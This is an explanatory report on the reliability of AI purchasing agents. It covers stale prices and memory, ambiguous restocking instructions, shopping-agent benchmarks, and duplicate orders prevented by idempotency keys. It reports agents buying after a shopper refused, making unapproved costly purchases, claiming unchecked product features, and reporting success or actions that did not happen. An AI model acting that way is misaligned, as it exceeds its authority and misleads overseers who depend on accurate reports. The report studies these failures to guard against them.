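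The perfect scores come from a small test in which the software could see every edit. A supplier changes its price list on its own computers, so the company's software would usually have to check for updates at intervals, and it could miss a change made between checks. The software also doesn't correct conclusions the agent has already drawn. If the agent has noted that one supplier is the cheapest, the note remains after the software corrects the price it was based on.

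### Old facts in long-term memory

Long-term memory may hold an old fact alongside its replacement for months. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which a later remark made an earlier fact obsolete without saying so. For example, a user says that he cycles to work, and months later mentions a broken leg. Each model had to say whether the old fact still held, respond to a request that assumed it did, and handle an ordinary request, such as planning the week's commute, whose answer depended on the change.

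Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 55.2% of all answers correct, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. The models were much worse at rejecting an old assumption than at answering a direct question about it. In the easier half of the scenarios, where the new remark concerned the same fact as the old one, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised that the old fact was outdated 92% of the time when asked directly. When a request relied on the old fact, the model objected only 30% of the time. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 35% and 2%.

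This result is worrying for standing instructions, which contain many assumptions made months ago. If an agent has an instruction to restock the storeroom on Mill Street and the manager mentions in another message that the team has moved, the agent may be able to state the new address and still send the gloves to the old one. However, the test scenarios involved personal assistants, and none involved buying supplies under a standing instruction.

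*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested whether agents acted on what they remembered. One of its three simulated settings was retail customer support, where an agent had to use a new address or an agreed refund amount in a later session. In the hardest tasks, the remembered fact changed between sessions. Across three models and all three settings, agents succeeded in 30% to 95% of these tasks when their memory searched for similar text, and in 70% to 100% when it overwrote old values.

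In an early run with the search-based memory, the search results included the latest value in 55 cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30. Mishra and Mishra also planted stale records in the customer-support memories at a rate of 30%. Success fell by 25 percentage points for a memory that combined search with overwriting, the only statistically significant drop after correction for multiple comparisons.

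In a repeat of the customer-support test with two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 75% of the tasks with the search-based memory and all of them with either kind of overwriting memory. The other model, Claude Opus 4.8, sometimes quoted the updated refund amount correctly but asked for a supervisor's confirmation before paying it. This counted as a failure in the test, but a company might well prefer it, since someone trying to commit fraud would also claim that an agreed amount had changed.

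*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) helps explain why search struggles with updated facts. A question about the cyclist Peter Sagan's current team matches a statement naming his old team roughly as well as one naming his new team. Across 468 facts that had changed, a standard similarity search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time.

Adding dates was a simple and effective remedy. One memory system in the test kept every version of each fact and nearly always ranked the current one first. A small model that read the top five results answered only 33% of questions correctly without dates, but 98% when each statement included its year. A second model improved from 68% to 96%.

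Memory products don't always let an agent check whether a stored fact is current. Murshed found that the two tested versions of Mem0 didn't return the date when each fact became valid. Graphiti marked old facts as invalid, but its default search didn't use those marks. It ranked a current fact first 35% of the time, compared with 83% when the search used them.

It is safest for a purchasing agent to read prices, pack sizes and addresses from the company's or supplier's records for every order instead of keeping them in long-term memory. Preferences may have to stay in memory, but each should have a date, and a new version should replace the old one.

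### A maximum age for each kind of data

Since the models so often fail to notice old data, ordinary software should check its age before an order goes out. The company sets a maximum age for each field, and the software holds the order if any field is older. The earlier formula, turned around, gives a starting point:

maximum age at decision = −ln(required chance) ÷ λ − wait until action

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the required chance is how likely the company wants the fact to still be true when the supplier acts. The table uses invented rates and a 12-hour wait.

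| Field | Average time between changes | Required chance | Maximum age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability at supplier | 5 days | 90% | 39 minutes |
| Price | 10 days | 90% | 13 hours |
| Stored preferences | 180 days | 95% | 9 days |
| Supplier terms | 1 year | 95% | 18 days |
| Pack size | 2 years | 99% | 7 days |
| Delivery address | 5 years | 99.9% | 32 hours |

The address changes least often but needs checking more often than the pack size, because a wrong address would spoil every order. The storeroom's own stock count changes whenever someone takes a box, so the company should decide how many boxes the count can be out by and set its maximum age from the usual rate of use.

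The main drawbacks are the work of estimating these rates and the delays to good orders when a limit is too strict. The check also needs a timestamp that shows when the supplier last confirmed the price. If the company's software downloads the same outdated file every hour and labels it with the download time, the prices will always seem less than an hour old.

### A heartbeat for the feed

A heartbeat is a signal that the feed sends at fixed intervals even when no price has changed. If the supplier sends one every five minutes and the company's software holds orders after three missed signals, the agent's orders stop about 15 minutes after the feed fails, rather than at the Monday review. A heartbeat costs little to run, but the supplier has to provide it, and a brief network fault can hold up good orders.

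A heartbeat can also miss a frozen price list, because the program that sends it may keep running after the one that updates the prices has stopped. A more reliable check uses a dummy product. The supplier changes its price every hour, and the company's software checks that each new price arrives by the same route as the real ones.

If the supplier won't help, the company can count price changes. A single unchanged price is weak evidence that the data is out of date, since a price that changes every 10 days on average has about a 50% chance of staying the same for a week. But 100 such prices should produce about 10 changes a day. If they change independently, the chance of a day with none is exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. This check doesn't work for a supplier that changes all its prices on one day a month.

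### A fresh read and a conditional order

Just before submitting an order, the ordering software can request the current price, stock and pack size from the supplier, bypassing the cache. If anything has changed, the agent has to decide again. If the supplier acts within a minute, the chance that the price still holds is about 99.99%. For the restocking company, this means 200 extra requests a day, which matters little unless the supplier limits requests. The software should make the request every time rather than leaving the choice to the model.

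Checking the price again just before sending an order removes the 12-hour wait only if the company itself is holding the order, for example to send it with the next morning's batch. If the supplier receives orders in the evening and processes them in the morning, the price can still change overnight.

A conditional order covers this gap. For example, an agent might order twelve boxes of 100 gloves at no more than $12.50 a box and tell the supplier to reject the order if it can't meet those terms. The price is then checked when the supplier processes the order. This works only if the supplier's system enforces the condition, so putting it in a comment that nobody reads isn't enough.

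Even with fresh data, the condition could cause up to ten of the 200 daily orders to fail because the price changed during the 12-hour wait, and the storeroom could run out of gloves if nobody places the order again. Allowing a small price increase, such as 2%, would let some of these orders through. After the feed has been frozen for a week, up to 106 orders a day could fail, which at least makes the fault visible. The condition doesn't help when another supplier has cut its price, because the order still goes through as agreed and the company pays more than it needed to.

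Consumer websites may not offer the agent a firm price. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) examined four merchant sites and found no offer signed by the merchant before purchase, so the agent had only its own record of what it saw. The assessment stopped before checkout, where a merchant might provide better evidence. A company that buys on account can ask its suppliers to confirm the price in writing.

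### Data that is current but wrong

Even a price that is only a second old can be wrong. *Get In, Decide, Prove* reports conflicting information at three of the four sites. One advertised a starting price lower than any available for the chosen dates, and another had two policy pages that gave different accounts of what a customer would get back after cancelling.

*CAVEAT* (2026) tested a related problem, drip pricing, in which a shop reveals the full price late. In a simulated shop, the search results showed the correct price of a product's basic version, but only the product page showed the price of the version the customer needed. In 35 of 60 runs, GPT-5.6-Terra-low made a worse purchase than it could have, each time choosing the product with the delayed price. Rereading the search results would not have helped, because they were up to date. The final check should therefore use the total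 payable for the exact items in the basket.

The company can also compare each price with the last invoice it paid for the same item and hold the order if they differ by more than, say, 20%. This would catch a catalogue error that lists a case of gloves as a single box, at ten times the price of a box. It would miss an 8% overcharge, and it would hold up an order with a genuine 25% price increase until someone approved it.

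## Testing how the agent reads its instructions

An agent with up-to-date data can still order the wrong thing if it misreads what the manager wants. Suppose the manager adds "keep 20 boxes of gloves in stock and buy the cheapest" to the standing instruction. A clerk who has worked in the storeroom for a year would know what she means, but an AI model has only her words, the catalogue and the company's records. Her words leave at least four points open.

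| Open point | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 20 boxes, for $250 | 20 cases of ten boxes, for $2,500 |
| "Cheapest" | Lowest price per pack: 50 gloves for $7.50 | Lowest price per glove: 100 gloves for $12.50 |
| "In stock" | On the shelf | On the shelf or on the way |
| Substitutes | Any disposable glove | Only the kind the staff use now |

If the supplier sells by the case and the agent enters 20 as the quantity, it might order 20 cases. Somebody will notice when 200 boxes arrive. The per-pack reading is harder to spot, because 20 boxes of 50 gloves cost $150, while 20 boxes of 100 cost $250. The invoice looks like a saving, although each glove costs 20% more. Two readings of each of the four points give 16 combinations, and the manager meant only one of them.

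### A month of reorders

The third point does the most damage over time. Suppose there are eight boxes on the shelf, the staff use one a day, and the supplier takes a week to deliver. Every morning the agent checks the stock and orders enough to reach 20. If it counts undelivered orders, it buys twelve boxes on the first day and then one a day to replace the box the staff used. If it counts only the shelf, this happens:

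| Day | On the shelf | Already on the way | Agent orders | Should order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 7 | 12 | 13 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 25 | 14 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 87 | 18 | 1 |
| 8 | 13 | 93 | 7 | 1 |
| 15 | 106 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 30 | 91 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Over 30 days the agent buys 112 boxes for $1,400 instead of 41 for about $513. It buys them all in the first eight days, so a manager who looks at the orders in the third week sees nothing wrong. If the same wording covers 50 products with similar prices and use, the company has about $44,000 of surplus stock.

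The result is much worse if the gloves are out of stock and the supplier accepts back orders. Nothing arrives, so the agent reorders every day. By the end of the month it has ordered 564 boxes for $7,050, when 20 boxes for $250 would have been right. Each order is for between 12 and 20 boxes and looks reasonable by itself. The price and the shelf count are correct, so the data checks pass.

Mona, the AI agent that ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a Stockholm café, had much vaguer instructions. According to The New Indian Express' *The barista is human*, Mona's developers told it to try to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the operational details on its own. They suspected that Mona forgot its earlier orders, which would produce the same pattern as leaving undelivered goods out of the count. In either case, the company's software should read open orders from the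 purchasing records and add them to the shelf count, so the total doesn't depend on the model's memory or interpretation.

### Instructions that conflict

The glove instruction can also contradict itself. Suppose the cheapest supplier takes three weeks to deliver, while another charges $1 more per box and delivers the next day. With eight boxes left, the agent can't both keep gloves in stock and buy the cheapest. The instruction doesn't specify which matters more, so the model has to choose, and it may choose differently next month.

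Conflicting instructions may also explain the $30,000 speaking slot at Davos that an agent obtained for Sebastian Heyneman. Andrew Lee, the founder of Tasklet, which makes the agent, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions. This is plausible, since "get me a slot" conflicts with "spend only what I can afford" when every slot is expensive. But CBS News doesn't quote the prompt, and Lee has an interest in blaming the wording rather than his product. Heyneman may not have mentioned a price. A spending cap would have blocked the purchase in either case, but it wouldn't have specified what the agent should do instead.

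Lee himself advised against using agents for shopping yet, because they are "fundamentally hard to trust".

### What shopping tests have found

Researchers have measured how often agents buy the wrong thing, mostly in simulated shops. *ShopSimulator* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) built one from listings on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, with about 120 similar products in each subcategory. In half of the test settings, a second AI model played a shopper who began with a vague request and gave details only when asked.

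To find out why agents failed, the researchers had GPT-5 classify the mistakes in Claude 4 Sonnet's failed runs. In nearly 80% of the mistakes made at the moment of purchase, the agent bought without confirming important details or after the shopper had refused.

The agent's prompt probably contributed, because its instructions could conflict. The agent had to confirm the product with the shopper and never buy after a refusal, but it also had to buy the most suitable product before the conversation ended, without confirmation if the shopper was still unsatisfied.

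*Shopping Companion* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find a user's preferences in long records of past conversations and then choose suitable products. In 27 of the 69 failed GPT-5 runs it examined (39%), the agent claimed that a product had some feature without opening the product page to check, usually because the title suggested it. In nine others, the agent recommended several products when the task called for one. The restocking agent would make the first mistake if it chose "medical gloves" by their title without checking whether they contain latex.

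*Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026) tested eight smaller models that anyone can download, with 160 trials each. A shopping trial counted as a success only if the final cart held exactly the right products in the right quantities. Success rates ranged from 30% to 57%.

They also recorded every step and found that the models failed for different reasons. Qwen3.5-35B found more of the wanted items than any other model but also added unwanted ones. Qwen3-30B often did too little, and about 16% of the actions it reported had no matching command in the log. A company should therefore check what its agent ordered against the supplier's records rather than rely on the agent's summary.

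Larger models also struggle when a purchase has many requirements. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) asked agents to fill a basket within a budget and apply the right coupons. GPT-5.5 passed more than 83% of both the product checks and the rule checks, but it failed nearly 40% of the tasks because missing one requirement meant failing the whole task. Likewise, if an agent resolves each of the four open points in the glove instruction correctly 90% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, it gets all four right only 66% of the time.

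| Test | Best model | Tasks fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, January 2026 | GPT-5 | 33% |
| Yu and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5 | 64.5% |
| *ComboShoppingBench*, August 2026 | GPT-5.5 | just over 60% |
| Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, September 2026 | best of eight open-weight models | 57% |

These tasks differ too much for the percentages to show a trend. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so its scores are a poor guide to how often the best agents fail in late 2026. None of the tests includes a frontier model released after August, though the GPT-5.5 result shows that failures on complicated purchases were still happening in the summer. None of these percentages is an error rate for restocking, which mostly repeats familiar purchases. Simulated shoppers also differ from real ones. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde found that theirs sometimes made up for a poor search by giving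 the exact product name.

### How models fill the gaps

When an instruction leaves something open, the model still has to choose. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) measures what influences that choice. It uses a mock shop called ACES, which shows eight products in two rows of four and randomly varies their positions, prices, ratings and badges.

The newest models in the test made almost no mistakes when the prompt stated one clear requirement, such as a budget, colour or brand. Older models had made many more. Without a stated requirement, irrelevant details such as a product's position had large effects on what the models chose. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time when the product was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column, while Gemini 2.5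 Flash favoured the two right-hand columns.

An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. When one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 chose a more expensive one about 9% of the time, although nobody had told it to put price first.

Telling the models to ignore position barely helped. Also telling them to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price, but some position bias remained. The bias also appeared when the models received a plain list of product data instead of a web page, which is how a company's agent would probably read a supplier's catalogue.

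Allouah and colleagues tested 2025 models, and newer ones may have different or weaker biases. But a company can buy the cheapest gloves without waiting for a better model, because ordinary software can calculate the price per glove and sort the list. The company then needs the model only to judge whether two descriptions refer to the same kind of glove.

### One misreading at many buyers

If a model tends to read "in stock" as "on the shelf", it may do so for every company that uses it. ACES gives some evidence that an agent's choices depend on its model. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each picked it about 25% of the time from the same selection. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. An update like this could change many companies'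 purchases on the same day, even if none had edited its agent's instructions.

These companies would then make errors at the same time, just as the restocking agent's wrong orders occur together when a price feed breaks. If there is a 1% chance in a given month that a faulty update makes the model misread such instructions, there is a 1% chance that all of these companies are affected at once, whether there are 100 or 1,000.

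Nagaraj and Lee prove a more general version of this result. They measure expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, for a group of agents built on one model. Because the agents share a model, this loss cannot fall below a certain minimum, however many agents join the group. Only preventing the fault or reducing dependence on the shared model lowers that minimum.

Neither work shows that this has happened with real purchases. ACES involved no real money or standing instructions, and Nagaraj and Lee's result is a theorem about agents that share a fault. Companies word their instructions differently and buy from different suppliers, so the same model may misread one company's instruction but not another's.

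The result still matters inside a single company. A second agent that checks the first one's orders gives less protection if both run on the same model, because both may misread the instruction in the same way. An agent on a different model, or a fixed rule in ordinary software, is a more independent check.

### Rewriting the instruction as fields

The first step in testing an instruction is to replace the sentence with fields that software can check.

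| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Product | Nitrile gloves, medium, from the approved list |
| Unit | Box of 100 gloves |
| Target | 20 boxes |
| Stock counted | On the shelf plus ordered but not delivered |
| Price compared | Per glove, including delivery |
| Substitutes | None without approval |
| Latest delivery | 7 days |
| If the aims conflict | Meet the delivery date first, then minimise price |

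The agent no longer has to interpret the quantity, which is the target minus the boxes on the shelf minus the boxes on the way. On the second morning, this gives 20 − 7 − 12 = 1. If the agent asks for 13, the software can reject the order before it reaches the supplier.

Writing the fields takes perhaps ten minutes per product, although many products can share the same values. If the manager types 200 instead of 20, the software will enforce the wrong number. Fields work best for routine goods. They would be hard to write for a task like "find a suitable gift for a retiring colleague", and an agent with that task should probably ask before it buys.

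### Replaying past orders

Next, the company can run the agent on past orders with purchasing switched off. For each order, the company gives the agent the stock, prices and open orders as they stood at the time, then compares the agent's choice with what the human buyer ordered. When they differ, someone has to decide which was right, since the buyer may have made mistakes too.

The replay has to cover several days in sequence. On the first day of the glove example, the agent orders twelve boxes under either reading of "in stock", so it would pass a test of that order alone. The mistake appears only on the second day, and only if the test software has added the agent's first order to the records. If the test uses the buyer's historical stock levels throughout, it will not show the surplus building up.

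If the company replays 200 separate orders and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the agent gets fewer than 1.5% of such orders wrong, provided the errors are independent and the past orders resemble future ones. Often they don't. If no supplier ran out of gloves last month, for example, the replay won't test how the agent handles back orders. The company should add invented cases for the situations that worry it most, such as a delayed delivery, a supplier that sells only by the case or a cheaper glove in the wrong material. It should also run each case several times, because a model can give different answers to the same input.

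The company can also use the replay to compare phrasings by running the same cases with "keep 20 boxes in stock", "top up to 20 boxes, counting undelivered orders" and the full set of fields. If the orders differ, at least one phrasing is ambiguous or the agent is inconsistent. The company can learn this without knowing the right answer in advance. It can run a similar test by shuffling the supplier's product list. If the agent buys different gloves when only their position has changed, something other than the instruction is affecting its choice.

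Agreement is weaker evidence because a model may misread every version in the same way. An update can change a model's choices, so the company should repeat the replay whenever it changes the model or the instruction.

### First orders and gradual release

Even a good replay leaves out how real suppliers respond, so a person should confirm the first live order of each product, and the first with a new supplier or pack size. If the instruction covers 300 products, the initial confirmations take about five hours at one minute each, and the company does them only once. The ordering software should hold each of these orders until someone approves it, since results from *ShopSimulator* suggest that an agent may buy without confirmation even when its prompt requires it.

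One confirmation per product isn't enough for restocking. The first glove order is correct under either reading, so someone should also confirm the second if the agent places it before the first has arrived. The approval screen should show the target, the boxes on the shelf, the boxes on the way and the total after the order. A reviewer who sees 7, 12 and 32 next to a target of 20 can easily spot the mistake.

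After that, the agent can take over a small share of the orders while people continue to place the rest. At 5%, it places about ten orders a day, worth $1,500. If it gets every order wrong for a week, the wrong orders total $10,500, compared with $210,000 for a full release. The company should assign whole products to the agent instead of a random 5% of orders. With random assignment, people and the agent would take turns reordering the same gloves, and the error might not show. The trial should also last longer than the slowest delivery, which for these gloves means more than a week.

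A small release can miss a rare problem. If the agent misreads the instructions for 2% of products and the trial covers 15 of the 300, there is about a 74% chance that the trial includes none of the affected products. The company could then move to 25% of orders and later to all of them, pausing at each stage long enough to receive and check some deliveries. This delays the savings from automation by several weeks. For a household with three orders a week, confirming the first few purchases is enough.

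### When the agent should ask a question

An agent can ask when it is unsure what an instruction means, but asking about every order would bring back the three hours of daily approvals that the standing instruction was meant to avoid.

Suppose answering a question takes a minute of the manager's time, which costs 50 cents, and a misreading would lose $12 on one order. The question is worth asking if the chance of a misreading is above 0.5 ÷ 12, or about 4%. If the answer also settles the next 50 orders, the potential loss is about $600 and the threshold falls below 0.1%. The agent should therefore ask early about anything that affects every order, such as whether "in stock" includes deliveries on the way. The company should save the answer as a field so that the agent doesn't ask again.

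Tests suggest that questions help only somewhat. In Yu and colleagues' test, GPT-5's success rate rose from 64.5% to 70% when a simulated user told it which preferences it had missed or got wrong. In Wang and colleagues' basic setting, GPT-5 chose the right product 41% of the time when it had the whole request at the start, but 29% when it had to ask for the details. Claude 4 Sonnet did better when it had to ask, at 38% compared with 30%. Some models evidently ask better questions than others, or make better use of the answers.

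When the agent asks questions may matter too. *EComAgentBench* (2026) compared seven models on long shopping tasks in which users didn't state everything they wanted. The GPT models tended to ask early, while Claude Opus 4.6 searched extensively first, asked late and had the best accuracy. Opus may have been more accurate for other reasons, but an agent that searches first can ask about specific products. "Do you want the vinyl gloves at $9 or the nitrile ones at $12.50?" is easier to answer than "What kind of gloves do you want?"

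Questions also cause delays. If the agent asks on Friday morning and the manager answers on Monday, the gloves arrive three days later. With eight boxes on the shelf and a week's delivery time, the storeroom runs out of gloves for two days. The company can avoid this by setting a rule for unanswered questions. For example, after a few hours the agent could order the smallest quantity that fits a reasonable reading of the instruction, from the usual supplier, and leave the rest until the manager replies.

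## Preventing duplicate orders after a lost connection

Even an agent that reads its instructions correctly can place the same order twice. Suppose it orders twelve boxes of gloves for $150 and the connection drops before the supplier's confirmation arrives. After 30 seconds the ordering software reports a timeout, which means only that it received no answer. The agent can't tell which of three things happened.

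| What happened | If the agent gives up | If the agent sends the order again |
|---|---|---|
| The order never reached the supplier | No gloves | 12 boxes |
| The supplier accepted the order, but the confirmation got lost | 12 boxes | 24 boxes |
| The order is still on its way | 12 boxes, a little later | 24 boxes, once the first order arrives |

An agent can avoid a duplicate by checking the supplier's order list before resending an order, provided the supplier has already accepted the order and the list is up to date. But an order still on its way to the supplier won't be on the list, so the agent can't distinguish it from one that never arrived.

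### How often agents create duplicates

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how agents handle this problem in a test environment called LIMBO, which simulates six office services, including billing, email and a ticket system. The agents had to complete tasks such as charging three customers and notifying the finance team. LIMBO made the services fail in controlled ways and kept a hidden record of every action that took effect. The study covered nine models and 25,930 runs, some of them in existing agent programs such as GitHub's Copilot CLI.

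In the main test, each instruction ended with a request to perform every action exactly once. The table shows how often the agents still produced a duplicate. It leaves out the ninth model, GPT-4.1, because its runs were incomplete.

| What went wrong | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| The service acted, but the confirmation got lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| The service acted, but reported a server error | 8% | 47% |
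| The request was still on its way after the timeout | 56% | about 70% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 75% |

The frontier models did well after a lost confirmation because they usually checked whether the order had gone through before trying again. Checking failed when the request was still on its way, because there was no order to find yet. When a request is delivered twice, the agent receives an ordinary confirmation and has no reason to check.

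A better model therefore helps with some of these failures but not others. When an immediate check could show whether the order had gone through, differences between models accounted for 53% of the variation explained by Li's statistical analysis. When it couldn't, the model accounted for only 8%, and the service's rules, such as whether it accepted idempotency keys, accounted for 81%. The choice of agent program hardly mattered in either case.

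When the request was still on its way, GPT-6 Astra produced duplicates 25% of the time, compared with 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. In one run, Astra asked a human operator what had happened instead of sending the request again.

When Li removed the sentence about acting exactly once from the instruction, duplicates from failures that a check could settle rose from 4% to 7% for frontier models and from 29% to 51% for weaker ones. The sentence is easy to include, but it had almost no effect on double deliveries.

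These percentages apply only after a failure, and LIMBO caused the failures deliberately. If one order in a thousand were delayed this way, the restocking agent would have 1.4 delayed orders a week. At the 56% rate, these would lead to 0.8 duplicates a week, worth about $120. LIMBO also included no shops, so the rates for real suppliers may differ.

### False reports of success

In 90% of the 1,279 main-test runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. In 80%, it also listed no actions in the final report's field for uncertain outcomes. The agent often had no sign of the duplicate, which might have appeared only after the run ended. But after a timeout and a retry, it could still have reported that the outcome was uncertain.

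A manager who reads the agent's daily summary would therefore miss most duplicates, which is another reason to check the orders against the supplier's records. The software should repeat that check the next day, after any late orders have arrived.

### An order that arrives late

The following example uses a 90-second delay, as LIMBO did in its main test. The supplier's order list runs two minutes behind.

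| Time | Event | Orders on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00:00 | The agent sends the order | 0 |
| 9:00:30 | The connection times out | 0 |
| 9:01:30 | The supplier accepts the first order | 0 |
| 9:02:30 | The agent, having waited two minutes, checks the list | 0 |
| 9:02:35 | The agent sends the order again, and the supplier confirms it | 0 |
| 9:03:30 | The first order appears | 1 |
| 9:04:35 | The second order appears | 2 |

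The agent allowed for the two-minute lag but counted it from the timeout. It should have counted from when the supplier accepted the order, but it had no way of knowing when that was. In LIMBO, 123 agents waited at least a minute before repeating a delayed request, and all of them created a duplicate. Nearly all of them made the same mistake of counting from the timeout.

Li proves that checking cannot fully solve the problem unless the company knows the longest possible delay. Suppose an agent follows a rule that ensures the company gets its gloves even if the first order never arrives. The agent must then resend the order at some point, say within an hour. If the first order is only delayed and takes three hours to arrive, the agent sees exactly what it would have seen during that hour if the order had been lost. It therefore resends the order, and the company gets 24 boxes. Waiting longer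 before resending doesn't rule this out, because the first order could be delayed even longer.

If the supplier guarantees a maximum delay, the agent can wait that long, plus the lag in the order list, before checking the list. In the example, that is three and a half minutes after the first attempt. When every delay in LIMBO was 90 seconds, software that assumed a two-minute limit avoided duplicates in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, assuming a one-hour limit raised the average time per run to 50 minutes and still left duplicates in 16% of runs.

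Waiting is more practical for restocking than these results suggest. A glove order can usually wait until the afternoon, so it would be enough for the supplier to promise to discard any order it hasn't processed within two hours.

### How an idempotency key prevents the duplicate

An idempotency key is a unique label on a request that lets the seller's system carry out the request only once, however often the buyer sends it. If the glove order carries the key "A17", the agent can send it again at 9:02:35 with the same key. The supplier's system recognises the key and returns the confirmation of the first order. If the second request arrives first, the system carries out that one and ignores the other.

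Li's second proof shows that this is enough to guarantee exactly one order, provided that the supplier applies the rule correctly and keeps a record of the key. The supplier processes at most one copy of the order because all copies have the same key, and at least one because the agent keeps sending until it gets a confirmation.

In LIMBO's original setup, only billing and one social media platform accepted keys. When Li made keys available for every action that wasn't already safe to repeat, four models attached them in 98% of runs with a failure, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The rate fell from 61% to 9% for delayed requests and from 74% to 7% for double deliveries.

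The remaining duplicates came from agents that omitted or changed the keys. In 432 cases, agents repeated a delayed request with its original key, and none of these created a duplicate. In 56 other cases, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these led to a duplicate. In two more, the agent made up a new key for the second attempt, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both led to duplicates.

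### Justified retries and lucky ones

A retry can turn out well even when the agent had no good reason to make it. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) distinguishes harmless retries from justified ones. It counts a retry as justified if the seller guarantees that repeating a request with the same key won't have a second effect, or if there is proof that the first attempt ended without an effect and can't have one later. An empty order list isn't such proof. If the agent resends the glove order without a key because the list is empty, the retry is unjustified, even if the first order was lost and the retry does no harm.

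RetryBench tests this by asking a model to make one decision after a timeout, then working out the result in each of the three hidden situations. The tasks come from software development, such as publishing a release. In one experiment, the prompt gave the original key and explained how keys worked, but also included a second key that was useless for the task. GPT-5.6 Luna used the correct key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the second one an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". In the other 30, Luna chose the wrong key 11 times and left the matter unresolved 19 times.

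Each of the 11 wrong choices would have been harmless if the first attempt had failed, but would have created a duplicate in the other two situations. All 11 would have passed a test that included only failed first attempts. Two other GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, always used the correct key. The experiment covered only four tasks with the models' reasoning turned off, so it doesn't show how often Luna would make this mistake in practice.

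A company's records may show no duplicates after a year of retries without keys because the supplier's connection always failed before orders got through. If the supplier starts receiving orders but losing the confirmations, each retry without a key will create a duplicate.

### A failure at the seller

A lost connection usually affects one order, but a failure in the seller's system can affect every order the agent sends until someone fixes it. Suppose the restocking company buys everything through one online marketplace, and for six hours the marketplace accepts orders but sends no confirmations. At 200 orders a day, 50 orders time out, worth $7,500 in total. The number of duplicates depends on how the agent and its software respond.

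| Response | Extra orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The software automatically resends each order three times, without a key | 150 | $22,500 |
| The agent resends each order once without checking | 50 | $7,500 |
| The agent checks the order list first, and the list is up to date | almost none | almost nothing |
| The agent checks first, but the marketplace is holding orders in a queue | about 28 | $4,200 |
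| Every attempt carries the original key, and the marketplace honours it | 0 | $0 |

The 28 extra orders come from applying Li's 56% rate to all 50. The true figure could easily be close to 0 or 50, because an agent will probably respond in much the same way each time it faces the same situation.

Many software libraries include automatic retries that are hidden from the model. When Li added such retries to LIMBO, the share of runs with no duplicates and no missing actions fell from 72% to 50%. The company should turn off automatic retries for any order without a key. It should also pause new orders to a seller after a few timeouts in a row, so that fewer orders end up in doubt.

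Keys won't prevent duplicates if the software records the 50 orders as failures. The agent will see low stock the next morning and order the same goods again, and the marketplace will accept these orders because they have new keys. The software should count an order with an unknown outcome as on the way until the seller confirms or rejects it.

### Who creates the key and how long it lasts

The company's ordering software should create the key, because models sometimes omit or change it. The procedure is short:

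1. When the agent decides to buy, the software creates a random key and saves it with the order before sending anything.
2. Every retry uses the saved key and exactly the same contents.
3. If the price or quantity has to change, the software first finds out what happened to the original order, and only then creates a new order with a new key.
4. Retries stop before the seller's system deletes the key.

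*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) instead uses a key calculated from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a time slot, so the software can rebuild the key if it is lost. But with one-hour slots, an order first sent at 9:59 would get a different key when resent at 10:01, and two storerooms that each want twelve boxes in the same hour could share a key and receive only one delivery between them. A saved random key avoids both problems.

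The key has to last longer than the time between the first attempt and the final retry. Spree Commerce, which makes software for online shops, stores responses for 24 hours. The payroll service Deel does the same and treats a key as new after that. With a 24-hour limit, the key for an order that times out at 18:00 on Friday expires on Saturday evening. A manager who resends the order on Monday morning with the original key could buy the gloves twice. The purchasing software could stop retrying after 20 hours, for example, and leave the order for someone to settle with the seller.

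### What the commerce protocols require

Two public standards describe how agents place orders with online shops. Google and Shopify developed the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) with several large retailers, and OpenAI and the payments company Stripe introduced the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in 2025, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

The January version of UCP's *Checkout Capability* (2026) lists the key as a required part of each request, but says only that sellers "should" support it for operations that change something. A seller could arguably ignore the key and still comply. A seller that supports keys must store each one with its result for at least 24 hours, return that result if the request is repeated, and reject a request that reuses the key with different contents. Shopify is stricter about the steps that matter most, and requires a unique key whenever an agent completes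 or cancels a checkout. A company should ask each seller which version it uses, because Google's *Native checkout REST API implementation* already follows an April version.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Checkout* documentation makes keys optional and gives no minimum lifetime for them. xpay's *ACP* page lists guidance on the lifetime as an open issue. But the seller tests in OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* include repeating a request with the same key to confirm that the result is the same. The protocol also returns an error instead of creating a second order when an agent tries to complete the same checkout twice, though this doesn't help if the agent starts a new checkout.

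ACP matters less than it did. OpenAI narrowed the protocol's scope to product discovery in March 2026, and the *ACP* page from Lumar, a company that assesses websites for agents, described the protocol's use as receding in November.

### Sellers that accept no keys

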